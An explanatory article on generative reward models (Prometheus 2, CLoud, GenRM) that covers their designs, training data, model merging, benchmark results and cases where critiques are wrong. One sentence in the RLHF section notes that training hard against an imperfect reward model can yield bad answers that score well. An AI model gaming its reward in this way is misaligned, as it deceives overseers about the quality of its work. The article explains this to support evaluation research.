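# Generative reward models that write critiques: Prometheus 2, CLoud and GenRM as verifiers

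## What is a generative reward model?

A generative reward model is a language model that judges another model's answer by writing text. It typically writes a short critique and then gives a verdict, which may be a yes or no, a grade, a number or a choice between two answers. Developers use models as judges because they need to score far more answers than people could grade by hand. Most earlier scoring models produced only a number. Developers hope that a generative model will catch more mistakes because it works through the answer in writing before scoring it.

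Three models from 2024 show the main designs. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) presents an open model that grades answers against a rubric, a written description of what earns each grade. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLoud, which writes a critique and then computes a score from it. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenRM, which checks solutions to reasoning problems and uses the probability it gives to the word "Yes" as the score.

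### What the scores are for

The term "reward model" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and a numerical reward steers it towards what worked. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, Wu (2025) defines a reward model broadly as anything that evaluates an output and returns a signal of its quality, and notes that reward models are also called "verifiers" or "evaluators". "Verifier" is the usual term for one that judges whether a solution is correct.

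One use of reward models is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual objective as the reward minus a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training hard against it can produce bad answers that score well.

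The other main use, Best-of-N selection, does not change the language model. The model produces N answers to one problem, the verifier scores each, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. A good verifier makes a correct answer more likely to be selected, but it cannot help if all N are wrong.

Some tasks don't need a reward model, because a program can check the output by running unit tests on code or comparing a final number with a known solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such checkers depend on problems with known answers. Developers use reward models for other tasks, and also to filter the text that models generate for further training.

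### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate GenRM with a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Tim cancels his $60 cable package and switches to streaming. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for buying them together. How much does he save?

The solution under review prices the Hulu and Disney Plus bundle at 80% of $10, which is $8. It adds $10 for Netflix to get $18, then subtracts that from $60 to get an answer of $42. This is wrong because Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, so the bundle costs $20, or $16 after the discount. Tim's new bill is therefore $26, and he saves $34. The mistake is easy to miss because the steps are in a sensible order and the arithmetic is correct for the figures used.

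### The two older kinds of evaluator

A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To build a discriminative reward model, developers usually replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the model on labelled examples. Ankner and colleagues stress that, because this model writes no text, any reasoning it does about an answer must happen implicitly, within one pass through the network.

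The labels come in two forms. When they are preferences between pairs of answers, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and if r(A) is 2 higher than r(B), the probability is about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a single reward has no fixed meaning. When the labels mark each solution as right or wrong, developers train the model to output a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. A discriminative verifier of this type gave Tim's incorrect $42 solution a score of 0.999, and its output didn't explain the score.

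A prompted judge, by contrast, is an ordinary language model, with no special training, that a user asks to assess an answer. This method is called LLM-as-a-Judge (LLM stands for large language model). The user can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt, and can read the model's reasons. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, as Mahan and colleagues recount.

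Models that are only prompted to judge tend to judge less accurately than models trained for the job. Mahan and colleagues measured the gap with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the prompt asked only for the better of two answers, the model matched the labels of a general instruction-following dataset on 52% of pairs, barely above chance. When the prompt asked for reasoning first and the researchers took a majority vote over 32 attempts, agreement rose to 68%. Reward models trained on the same dataset reached 73 to 74%.

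Proprietary judges such as GPT-4 also have practical drawbacks. Outsiders can't inspect their training data, and using them costs money. Kim and colleagues wanted an alternative, but open models that hadn't been trained as judges were a poor substitute. They often failed to give a verdict in the format the prompt asked for, and the researchers had to rerun them until they produced a readable score.

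### What the generative model takes from each

A trained generative evaluator writes out its reasoning like a prompted judge, but is also trained on labelled judgements like a discriminative model. Ankner and colleagues describe CLoud as groundwork for unifying the two approaches. The combination works as intended on the Tim problem. GenRM rejects the solution in its critique, writing that the two services cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it, and ending with "No". It gives the solution a score of 0.0015.

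One example that the developers picked proves little, but broader comparisons give similar results. Liu and colleagues conclude that generative reward models generally outperform discriminative ones, and that discriminative ones in particular perform badly when the subject, difficulty or even layout of the answers changes. Generative models need more computation, however, because they make a pass for every token of the critique, whereas a discriminative model scores an answer in one pass. Liu and colleagues also say that generative models are harder to train, and recommend discriminative ones where computing power is scarce.

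The three 2024 models all write a critique. They part ways over how the verdict comes out.

| Model | What it writes | Where the verdict comes from | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 | Feedback, then a grade | The grade, as written text | A whole number from 1 to 5, or a choice between two answers |
| CLoud | A critique | A separate output layer, which takes in the prompt, the answer and the critique | A number on an open scale |
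| GenRM | A critique, then "Yes" or "No" | The probability of the token "Yes" | A number between 0 and 1 |

These differences matter when a developer wants to pick the best of sixteen answers. With only five grades, at least four of the sixteen must share a grade, and a single round of grading may leave several tied at the top. CLoud and GenRM produce finer scores that seldom tie. GenRM's score also reflects confidence, so a "Yes" at 55% ranks below a "Yes" at 99%. CLoud's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so they are good for ranking answers to the same prompt, but a single score, such as the 0.379 in the paper's illustration, does not show whether the answer is good.

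All three models can also write a different critique each time they run, and the score may change as well. A common remedy, which the papers call majority voting or self-consistency, is to sample several critiques of the same answer and average their scores. GenRM's score of 0.0015 for Tim's solution is such an average, and Zhang and colleagues use 32 critiques per solution by default.

### The name "GenRM", and use in 2026

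"GenRM" is ambiguous. Mahan and colleagues used the name for a different method from the same year, in which a model compares two answers and learns from its own reasoning. It has since become a general name for the class. *Think-RM* (2025) applies it to any language model trained to evaluate responses through natural-language reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also includes "Answer-Only" models, which give a verdict without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' model itself has a version that outputs only "Yes" or "No"; the version that writes critiques is called GenRM-CoT, for "chain of thought". From here on, GenRM means GenRM-CoT unless otherwise stated.

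In 2026, large developers use such evaluators to train their models. NVIDIA released one alongside its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, describing it as a "GenRM used for RLHF". DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping conventional scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to check by rule, the model being trained also acts as the generative reward model, guided by rubrics.

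### One answer or two

Single-answer judging, also called pointwise scoring or direct assessment, takes a problem and one answer and returns a score. Pairwise judging takes a problem and two answers and returns the better one. Prometheus 2 does both. CLoud and GenRM score one answer at a time, although CLoud learns its scale from pairs of answers.

Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring one when quality is a matter of taste, as with two polite replies to the same email. For checking reasoning, though, a pairwise verdict has the drawback of being relative. If Tim's $42 solution is compared with another that answers $50, one of them must win although both are wrong. Comparing every pair also takes many more judgments, since sixteen answers need 120 comparisons but only sixteen single scores. Developers sometimes do it anyway. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA report, describes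 RLHF in which the judge compares all pairs of the answers sampled for a prompt, ranking the two and giving each a helpfulness score.

### The whole answer or each step

The distinction that matters most for finding errors concerns how much of an answer one judgement covers. An outcome judgement covers all of it. A process judgement treats every step separately. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) expresses the two as mappings:

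- Outcome: (problem, answer) → score
- Process: (problem, [step 1, step 2, …, step N]) → [score 1, score 2, …, score N]

For Tim's solution, an outcome judgement is a single "No", or a number close to 0. A process judgement first needs the solution in pieces. GenRM's critique divides it into five:

1. Tim pays $60 for cable.
2. Netflix costs $10.
3. The bundle costs 80% of $10, which is $8.
4. Netflix and the bundle together cost $18.
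5. Tim saves $60 − $18 = $42.

A process judgement that marks each correct step 1 and each wrong step 0 might be [1, 1, 0, 0, 0]. The last two zeros are debatable, since steps 4 and 5 add and subtract correctly and go wrong only because they start from the $8 in step 3. A common solution is to ask only for the first wrong step, which here is clearly step 3.

Step scores can always be combined into a single score. One convention takes the lowest, on the view that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step, while *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* gets better results from a form of averaging. However, step scores can't be recovered from a single score. A score of 0.0015 means that the solution is almost certainly wrong, but any of the five steps could be at fault.

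The two kinds of judgement can also disagree. If the solution had contained a second mistake, adding $10 and $8 to get $26, it would have reached the right answer of $34. A grader who checks only the final answer would pass it, while one who checks each step would reject steps 3 and 4.

GenRM's critique of the real solution looks much like a process judgement. It goes through the five steps in order, marks steps 3, 4 and 5 as incorrect, and gives the right figures of $16, $26 and $34. But the verifier's score is only the probability of "Yes" at the end. The step marks affect the score only by influencing that last word, so a critique that placed the error in step 2 and still ended in "No" could have produced the same score.

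## How does Prometheus 2 grade a response against a rubric?

Prometheus 2 also gives one verdict on the whole answer, but it bases that verdict on a rubric that the user supplies with each request. The same reply can earn a 5 under a rubric for politeness and a 2 under one for accuracy. Kim and colleagues released a 7B version built on the open model Mistral and an 8x7B version built on Mixtral, a larger related model.

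### Grading one response

To grade a single response, the model takes in four texts:

- the instruction that the response is meant to carry out
- the response
- a reference answer, which is an example of a response that deserves a 5
- the rubric, which states a criterion and describes what earns each grade from 1 to 5

It then writes its feedback, a fixed marker and a whole number. As a mapping:

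f_direct: (i, r, a, e) → (v, s), where s is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5

Here i is the instruction, r the response, a the reference answer, e the evaluation criterion with its grade descriptions, v the written feedback and s the grade.

*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Prometheus 2's predecessor, gives an example in which the instruction is to explain photosynthesis to a middle school student. The criterion is whether a non-expert can understand the explanation, and the rubric gives a 1 to a response full of jargon and a 5 to one with none. The reference answer compares plants to little chefs, while the response being graded uses chemical formulas and words like "chloroplasts". Prometheus's feedback cites the unexplained terms and the lack of a relatable analogy, and its score is 3. The score doesn't reflect whether the biology is right, because the rubric doesn't cover that.

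The reference answer matters most when the question has a right answer. Kim, Shin and colleagues argue that an evaluator without a reference has to work out the answer itself before it can judge, so it is likely to fail on problems it can't solve. If the reference for Tim's cable bill ends in $34, the model only has to notice that $42 is different. Without the reference, it has to apply the discount to both services itself.

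### Choosing between two responses

For pairwise judging, with responses r_m and r_n, the mapping becomes:

f_pair: (i, r_m, r_n, a, e) → (v, s), where s is m or n

To choose between two responses, Prometheus 2 writes feedback comparing them and ends its output with "A" or "B". It cannot declare a tie. The rubric includes only the criterion, since descriptions of five grades would serve no purpose.

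### Where the training data came from

GPT-4 wrote nearly all the text that Prometheus 2 learned from. For the Feedback Collection, a dataset from the first Prometheus, the researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, a reference answer for each instruction, and five responses to each instruction, one for each grade. That makes 20,000 instructions and 100,000 graded responses.

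GPT-4 wrote each of these responses to match a grade set in advance in the prompt. For a grade of 2, for example, the prompt called for a response that would earn a 2 and feedback explaining why. It also called for responses as long as the reference answer, so that the evaluator would not learn to reward length.

Each grade in this dataset is therefore the one GPT-4 was asked to write a response for, and its responses did not always merit that grade. Kim, Shin and colleagues built a test set in the same way and had GPT-4 grade the responses afresh. The new grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the intended ones, where 1 means the two rise together in a perfect linear relation and 0 means they have no linear relation. By contrast, when GPT-4 graded two sets of ordinary chatbot responses in separate runs, the correlations between runs were 0.93 and 0.95.

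Kim and colleagues built the Preference Collection from the same material. Five responses to one instruction make ten pairs, so 20,000 instructions give 200,000 pairs. The existing grades determined the winner of each pair, so a response written to earn a 4 beats one written to earn a 2. The researchers then told GPT-4 which response had won and asked it to explain why, with a chain of reasoning that named the winner only at the end. The critiques read as if GPT-4 had reasoned its way to the verdict, although it was given the verdict first. This affects how far such critiques can count as reasons.

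Five annotators checked 200 of these comparisons. They found 99.5% consistent with the verdict and 98.5% suited to the criterion. In 88% of cases, they preferred the new comparison to the two older single-response critiques placed together. None of the three checks directly tested whether the criticisms were true.

### Merging two models into one

The obvious way to get a model that handles both formats is to train it on both datasets at once. Kim and colleagues instead trained two models and combined them:

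1. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on the Feedback Collection. Call its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, θ_d.
2. Fine-tune another copy of the same base model on the Preference Collection. Call its weights θ_p.
3. Combine the two models weight by weight:

θ = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p

With α at 0.5, the merge is a plain average of the two models' weights. If one weight is 0.30 in the grading model and 0.10 in the pairwise model, it becomes 0.20 in the merged model. The merged model is the same size as each original and needs no further training. When the researchers varied α, grading worked best at 0.5 and pairwise ranking at 0.3.

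They got slightly better results from a variant called DARE-Linear, which merges the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model's weights θ_0, namely θ_d − θ_0 and θ_p − θ_0. It sets a random share of each to zero and scales up the rest to compensate, so if it drops half the changes, it doubles the others. It then adds the weighted sum of these rescaled changes to θ_0. If it dropped nothing, the result would be the same as in the formula above.

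DARE-Linear is based on the idea that many of the weight changes from fine-tuning are redundant. For the 7B model, it raised the average correlation on grading benchmarks from 0.652 to 0.660, and average pairwise accuracy from 78.1% to 78.4%. Kim and colleagues write that they used it for both sizes, but their training settings list plain linear merging for the 7B model.

The choice between merging and joint training made a bigger difference. In the table, "grading" is the average correlation with GPT-4's grades on three benchmarks, and "pairwise" is the average agreement with human choices on three others.

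| Training | 7B, grading | 7B, pairwise | 8x7B, grading | 8x7B, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One format only | 0.539 | 72.6% | 0.625 | 75.4% |
| Both formats jointly | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Two models, merged | 0.610 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Joint training made both model sizes worse at grading than training on grades alone, while merging made them better. (The paper reports an average of 0.624 where the table has 0.610. The paper's average seems to include one benchmark result from the larger model, and the table uses the 7B result from the paper's main findings instead.) Merging improved the 7B model's pairwise ranking by less than a point.

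Averaging several models often helps in itself, so Kim and colleagues also merged pairs of models trained on the same format with different random seeds. Those merged models did slightly worse than a single one, so the benefit seems to come from mixing the formats. Nobody has a firm explanation for this, but Kim and colleagues suggest that the two tasks are similar enough for merging to work, though they differ enough to interfere when a model learns them together.

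### How well it agreed with people in 2024

The main test against human grades used FLASK, a benchmark with 200 prompts, 12 rubrics and 2,000 chatbot responses. Prometheus 2's grades correlated with the human grades at 0.545 for the 7B model and 0.555 for the 8x7B. Auto-J, the best earlier open evaluator in the comparison, reached 0.473, and GPT-4-1106, a November 2023 version, reached 0.679. In a straight-line fit, the 8x7B model's grades account for about 31% of the variation in the human grades (the correlation squared), and GPT-4's account for about 46%. Correlation ignores constant offsets, so an evaluator that always graded one point too low could still have a correlation of 1.

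In pairwise ranking, Kim and colleagues measured how often each model picked the response that people had preferred. The HHH Alignment set covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the other two sets contain pairs of chatbot answers. The figures exclude pairs that people called a tie.

| Benchmark | Mixtral, without judge training | Prometheus 2 7B | Prometheus 2 8x7B | GPT-4-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
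| HHH Alignment | 77.4% | 74.7% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| MT Bench Human Judgment | 71.4% | 70.8% | 72.0% | 79.9% |
| Auto-J Eval | 73.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 83.1% |

Prometheus 2 8x7B came close to GPT-4 on two of the three benchmarks. On MT Bench, though, its training raised accuracy by only about half a point over the original Mixtral. Its accuracy also fell from 72.0% to 61.7% on MT Bench, and from 80.0% to 66.5% on Auto-J Eval, when the researchers had it grade the two responses separately and then compared the grades.

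### What happens without a reference answer

The FLASK results depend on the reference answer. When Kim and colleagues removed it, the correlation with human grades fell from 0.545 to 0.425 for the 7B model and from 0.555 to 0.411 for the 8x7B. GPT-4's correlation fell much less, from 0.679 to 0.616. The 8x7B model's lead over Mixtral, the model it started from, shrank from 0.17 to 0.03.

The drop was smaller on BiGGen Bench, a later benchmark from the same group, where the 8x7B model fell from 0.472 to 0.424. *SPRI* (2025) explains that BiGGen Bench has a hand-written rubric for each prompt, whereas FLASK shares 12 rubrics among all its prompts. A detailed rubric may partly make up for a missing reference.

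This is a serious limitation for a verifier. Someone choosing among sixteen solutions to an unsolved problem has no reference answer to supply.

### Agreement is not correctness

Both kinds of result measure agreement about the overall quality of a response. Some of FLASK's rubrics concern logic, but others cover readability, conciseness or harmlessness, and one correlation summarizes them all. A model can therefore achieve a high correlation and still miss errors in reasoning.

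Kim, Shin and colleagues give an example in which the first Prometheus misses a bug. A C++ program is supposed to count how often a particular word appears in a file, but it overwrites the word it is looking for, so it counts every word. GPT-4's feedback identifies the bug, while Prometheus calls the program correct and efficient and gives it a score of 5.

People do not always notice such failures either. In the same paper, annotators preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time, in a test without maths or coding questions. In one logic puzzle, a man sees a pole's shadow fall to his right just after sunrise. The shadow points west, so he is facing south. The response under review gave east. GPT-4's feedback gave the correct direction and Prometheus's gave west, but the annotators complained that GPT-4's feedback was too abstract.

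*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether judges could identify the correct response. It used 350 pairs of responses to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The same model wrote both responses in a pair, one right and one wrong, so style offered few clues. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and got credit only if its verdicts held up in both orders. Prometheus 2 scored 34.9% at 7B and 40.3% at 8x7B. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 80.9%.

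Prometheus 2's scores below 50% mostly reflect inconsistent verdicts rather than a preference for wrong answers. The 7B model was inconsistent on 52% of the pairs and the 8x7B on 40%. A judge that guessed at random each time would score only 25% under this rule. Training still helped a great deal. Tan and colleagues found that a Mistral model without this training scored about 7%, because it nearly always chose the first response or, with another prompt, a tie.

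### Later models in the Prometheus line

The group also trained the 8x7B model further on BiGGen Bench and released the result on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This version did no better on JudgeBench, scoring 39.4%, and more than a third of its outputs contained no usable verdict.

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the main successor, *M-Prometheus*, on Qwen2.5. It is a family of multilingual models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They kept the method of writing responses to fit a grade chosen in advance, but used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4. They left the reference answer out of half the new examples so that the models would learn to grade without one.

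On RewardBench, an English test of choosing the better of two answers, the 7B version scored 76.8% against 72.1% for Prometheus 2 7B. Most of that improvement probably comes from the base model, since Qwen2.5 scored 78.2% with no judge training. The training helped much more with judging literary translation, raising the correlation with human rankings from 0.18 to 0.44. When Pombal and colleagues compared base models, they trained on both formats jointly "for simplicity" instead of merging.

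Researchers still use Prometheus 2 as a baseline. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' marks with those of a rule-based checker on plans in which an AI agent calls a series of software tools. Prometheus 2 generally came 20 to 30 points below six general-purpose models, and its agreement with them was close to chance. Its alignment with the checker was slightly lower in every setting when it was shown the correct plan.

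However, the test may understate how well Prometheus 2 judges responses, because it required four separate marks of 0, 0.5 or 1. Prometheus 2 was trained only to grade from 1 to 5 or to choose between A and B, and Kim and colleagues had warned that open models trained in one or two formats lose the flexibility to use others.

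## How does CLoud turn its own critique into a score?

Prometheus 2 writes its grade as text, whereas CLoud writes only the critique and computes the score separately. To do both, it has one language model with two output layers, which the paper calls "heads":

- The language layer, which every language model has, writes the critique.
- The reward layer is a small added network that outputs a single number. It works from the model's internal representation of the prompt, the answer and the critique together.

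Judging an answer y to a prompt x therefore takes two steps. The model samples a critique c, then computes a score from all three texts:

c ~ p(· | x, y)

score = r(x, y, c)

A discriminative reward model computes r(x, y) from the prompt x and the answer y, without a critique c. CLoud's reward layer has access to the answer as well as the critique, so the score can be accurate even when the critique is poor, and a good critique may not improve it.

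### The Bradley-Terry loss

CLoud learns to score from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y+) and one rejected (y−). Training minimises a loss, which is small when the Bradley-Terry formula gives the preferred answer a high probability of winning:

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y+, c+) − r(x, y−, c−))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the logarithm is natural, and c+ and c− are the critiques of the two answers. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, so training would adjust the scores more strongly.

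The label records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if many preferred answers in the training data are detailed or polite, a Bradley-Terry model may reward detail and politeness even where they don't matter. A critique could help by listing the particular answer's merits and faults before the model scores it. However, CLoud learns its scores from the same kind of label, so it can still pick up shortcuts, including ones in the wording of the critiques.

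### The three training stages

Ankner and colleagues took prompts from two public collections that cover general chat, instruction following and reasoning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt. A much larger teacher model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, chose the better answer in each pair and, in separate requests, wrote a critique of each answer.

The teacher's instructions were to think step by step about whether the answer was helpful, relevant and concise, to point out missing information, and not to give a number. Each request contained only one answer and didn't indicate whether it had won, so the critiques weren't written to justify a known verdict, unlike GPT-4's comparisons for Prometheus 2. But the critiques also didn't have to agree with the labels, so the teacher could have praised a rejected answer more than the preferred one.

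Training then has three stages:

1. **Imitate the teacher.** The base model learns to reproduce the teacher's critiques token by token. The critique loss, L_SFT, adds up −log p over the tokens of both critiques. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30.
2. **Replace the critiques.** The model from stage 1 writes its own critique of every answer in the training data, and these take the place of the teacher's.
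3. **Learn to score.** The researchers add the reward layer and train the whole model on the new data with a joint loss:

L_CLoud = L_RM + λ × L_SFT

The weight λ sets how much the critique loss counts relative to the scoring loss. Ankner and colleagues tried 3/4, 1 and 5/4, and found that 5/4 worked best for the 8B model and 3/4 for the 70B. If the critique loss for the pair above were 2, the 8B model's joint loss would be 0.37 + 1.25 × 2 = 2.87. They kept the critique loss so that the model would not lose its ability to write critiques or overfit to scoring.

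By stage 3, the critiques in both loss terms are the model's own, so L_SFT encourages the model to keep writing as it already does, including its mistakes. L_RM depends only on the scores. Ankner and colleagues write that human critiques would be ideal and that the teacher's are an approximation, but they report no check of whether the teacher's critiques were correct. A false criticism could therefore pass through all three stages uncorrected.

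### Gains over a discriminative reward model

Ankner and colleagues measured what the critique adds by training CLoud and a discriminative model on the same preference pairs, starting from the same Llama-3 base models at 8B and 70B. They tuned the settings of both and trained each with two random seeds.

CLoud's main test was RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard (trick questions and subtle differences), Safety and Reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the preferred answer the higher score. CLoud's average accuracy over the four categories was 4.65 percentage points higher than the discriminative model's at 8B and 5.84 points higher at 70B, with gains in every category. On Chat and Safety, the 8B CLoud model was more accurate than the 70B discriminative model.

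The other test was Best-of-N selection on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult open-ended prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model chose one. The 405B model then compared the chosen answer with one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With 16 answers to choose from, CLoud raised the win rate by 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B, equivalent to about nine and four prompts.

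These smaller gains are also harder to interpret because the judge was the model that had labelled the training pairs and written the critiques. Both reward models learned from the judge's labels, so the labels alone can't explain the difference between them. But only CLoud also learned from the judge's critiques, and it may have learned more of the judge's preferences from them. RewardBench doesn't have this problem, since its labels come from elsewhere.

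### A correct ranking with an incorrect critique

RewardBench scores a model only on how it ranks responses, and the paper's examples show that the critique may have little to do with that ranking. One example problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The equation x = 2/x − 1 has the solutions 1 and −2, so the answer is −2. The rejected solution contains a sign error and gives −1.

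Both CLoud models' critiques mark the wrong answer as correct. The 8B model's critique describes −1 as the only valid solution, and the 70B model's describes the final answer as correct. Yet both models score the right solution higher. The 8B model gives it 0.0027 and the wrong one −0.0149, and the 70B model gives them 0.0193 and 0.0046. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each difference gives only a 50.4% probability that the right solution is better, but each ranking counts as a full success on RewardBench.

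The layout of the solutions may have helped CLoud. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, found that people had written most of the preferred solutions in RewardBench's maths pairs and GPT-4 had written the rejected ones, which all ended with "# Answer". When they removed this difference, the accuracy of a discriminative model fell from 80.3% to 76.9%. The 70B CLoud model's critique of the wrong solution describes this marker as unnecessary. Ankner and colleagues did not test whether the marker affected CLoud's scores.

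### Why the model trains on its own critiques

Stage 2 replaces the critiques of a 405B model with those of a much smaller one. Ankner and colleagues tested this choice by training another version of CLoud only on the 405B model's critiques, and it did much worse. The last column of the table is the sum of the two before it and gives the difference between that version and the discriminative model. All figures are in percentage points.

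| Test | Size | CLoud's gain over the discriminative model | Effect of using the teacher's critiques | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 8B | +4.65 | −5.60 | −0.95 |
| RewardBench | 70B | +5.84 | −3.03 | +2.81 |
| ArenaHard, Best-of-16 | 8B | +1.84 | −3.31 | −1.47 |
| ArenaHard, Best-of-16 | 70B | +0.89 | −1.56 | −0.67 |

Only the 70B model on RewardBench kept any of its advantage. In the other three cases, the version trained on better critiques scored below a model that writes no critiques.

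Ankner and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. The teacher isn't available when CLoud scores a new answer, so the reward layer has to use a kind of critique it wasn't trained on. For example, if the teacher nearly always catches errors like the one in the $42 solution to Tim's cable problem, a reward layer trained on its critiques learns to treat "the calculation is correct" as strong evidence for a high score. A smaller model may write that sentence about wrong solutions much more often. Training on the smaller model's critiques would teach the reward layer to give the sentence less weight and rely more on the solution itself. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't examine what the reward layer relies on.

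*MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers models that answer questions about images and video, makes the opposite choice and trains its reward layer on critiques that people wrote and GPT-4o expanded, because the model's own critiques are noisy early in training. The two choices are compatible because the *MM-RLHF* model learns to write critiques and to score at the same time, whereas CLoud completes a full stage of training on writing critiques before its reward layer is trained on any.

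### When averaging several critiques helps

Ankner and colleagues also tried averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques of each answer. On RewardBench, this helped only in the Reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. It made no difference to Best-of-N selection on ArenaHard.

For the 8B model only, they then split the Reasoning pairs by answer length. Accuracy rose consistently with the number of critiques only for answers of one or two steps. For all the longer groups, it fell beyond eight critiques. This is a drawback for a verifier, because long solutions have more places where an error could go unnoticed.

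One possible explanation is that averaging removes random errors but not shared ones. Suppose a correct answer always scores 0.2, while a wrong one scores −1 if the critique catches the error and 1 if it doesn't. If 70% of critiques catch the error, a single critique ranks the pair correctly 70% of the time. The average score of the wrong answer over many critiques settles near −0.4, so the correct answer almost always scores higher. If only 30% catch it, that average settles near 0.4 and the wrong answer almost always scores higher, whereas a single critique would still rank the pair correctly 30% of the time. Longer solutions may produce more cases where most critiques miss the error, but Ankner and colleagues did not measure how often the critiques missed the same error.

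The result could also come from the way they counted steps, which they estimated from the average number of sentences in the two answers. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* that the Reasoning category combines maths solutions with pairs of correct and buggy programs. A long, intricate program can contain hardly any sentences, so the group with "one or two steps" may be largely code, and the split would then partly compare code with maths. Chance is a third possibility, because the effects are small and come from one model size. No experiment has separated these explanations.

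Other tests of vote averaging only partly agree. Yu and colleagues rebuilt CLoud on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with different preference data and averaged 32 critiques. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 89.3% on Reasoning, but it rose more on Safety, from 89.0% to 91.5%, where Ankner and colleagues had found no benefit. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains of earlier methods as marginal and attributes this to their training, which seldom aimed to make repeated judgements useful. The paper's own model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes a new set of criteria for each judgement, so its critiques differ in what they examine as well as in wording.

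### Critic-RM and synthetic critiques

CLoud needs a stronger model to write its first critiques, which is no help to a developer whose model is already among the strongest. Yu and colleagues designed Critic-RM to do without a teacher. Like CLoud, it writes a critique and then computes a score. Its training critiques come from the model itself, in three steps:

1. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, and gives the answer a grade from 1 to 10 with each critique.
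2. The researchers keep a pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average grade.
3. The model either grades the remaining critiques, so that the researchers can keep the best two, or merges them into summaries.

Critic-RM also changes the weights of the two losses during training. In the first of two passes through the data, it learns only to write critiques. In the second, the weight on the critique loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, while the weight on the scoring loss rises from 0 to 0.9. Yu and colleagues chose this order because critique writing benefits from repeated training, whereas reward models tend to overfit after one pass.

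On RewardBench, with the same base model and preference data, a discriminative model scored 86.4%, CLoud 87.6%, and Critic-RM 89.6% with summaries or 90.5% with the best-two method. Critic-RM's filtering therefore seems to help, and accuracy fell when the researchers left it out. But the filter compares average grades with the preference label, so a critique with false reasons can pass if the grades are in the right order. GenRM's training also filters critiques by their verdicts.

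CLoud's lead over the discriminative model was only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 in the original paper, perhaps partly because the starting model was stronger. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simpler design, in which a separate language model writes the critiques and the reward model only reads them. The same language model writes the critiques in training and in use, so the reward model never has to handle critiques from an unfamiliar source, but the user has to run two models.

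The quality of the critic made a large difference when Ye and colleagues trained a weak base model, Llama-2-7B, on 5,000 pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning category was 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and 43.1% with critiques from the small Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they started from Command R, which had already been trained on a large amount of preference data, accuracy was 90.3% without critiques and 87.1% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. The benefit also shrank as they added training pairs. With critiques from Command R+, the next-best critic after GPT-4 Turbo, it had mostly disappeared at around 200,000 pairs. They acknowledge that some critiques may be wrong.

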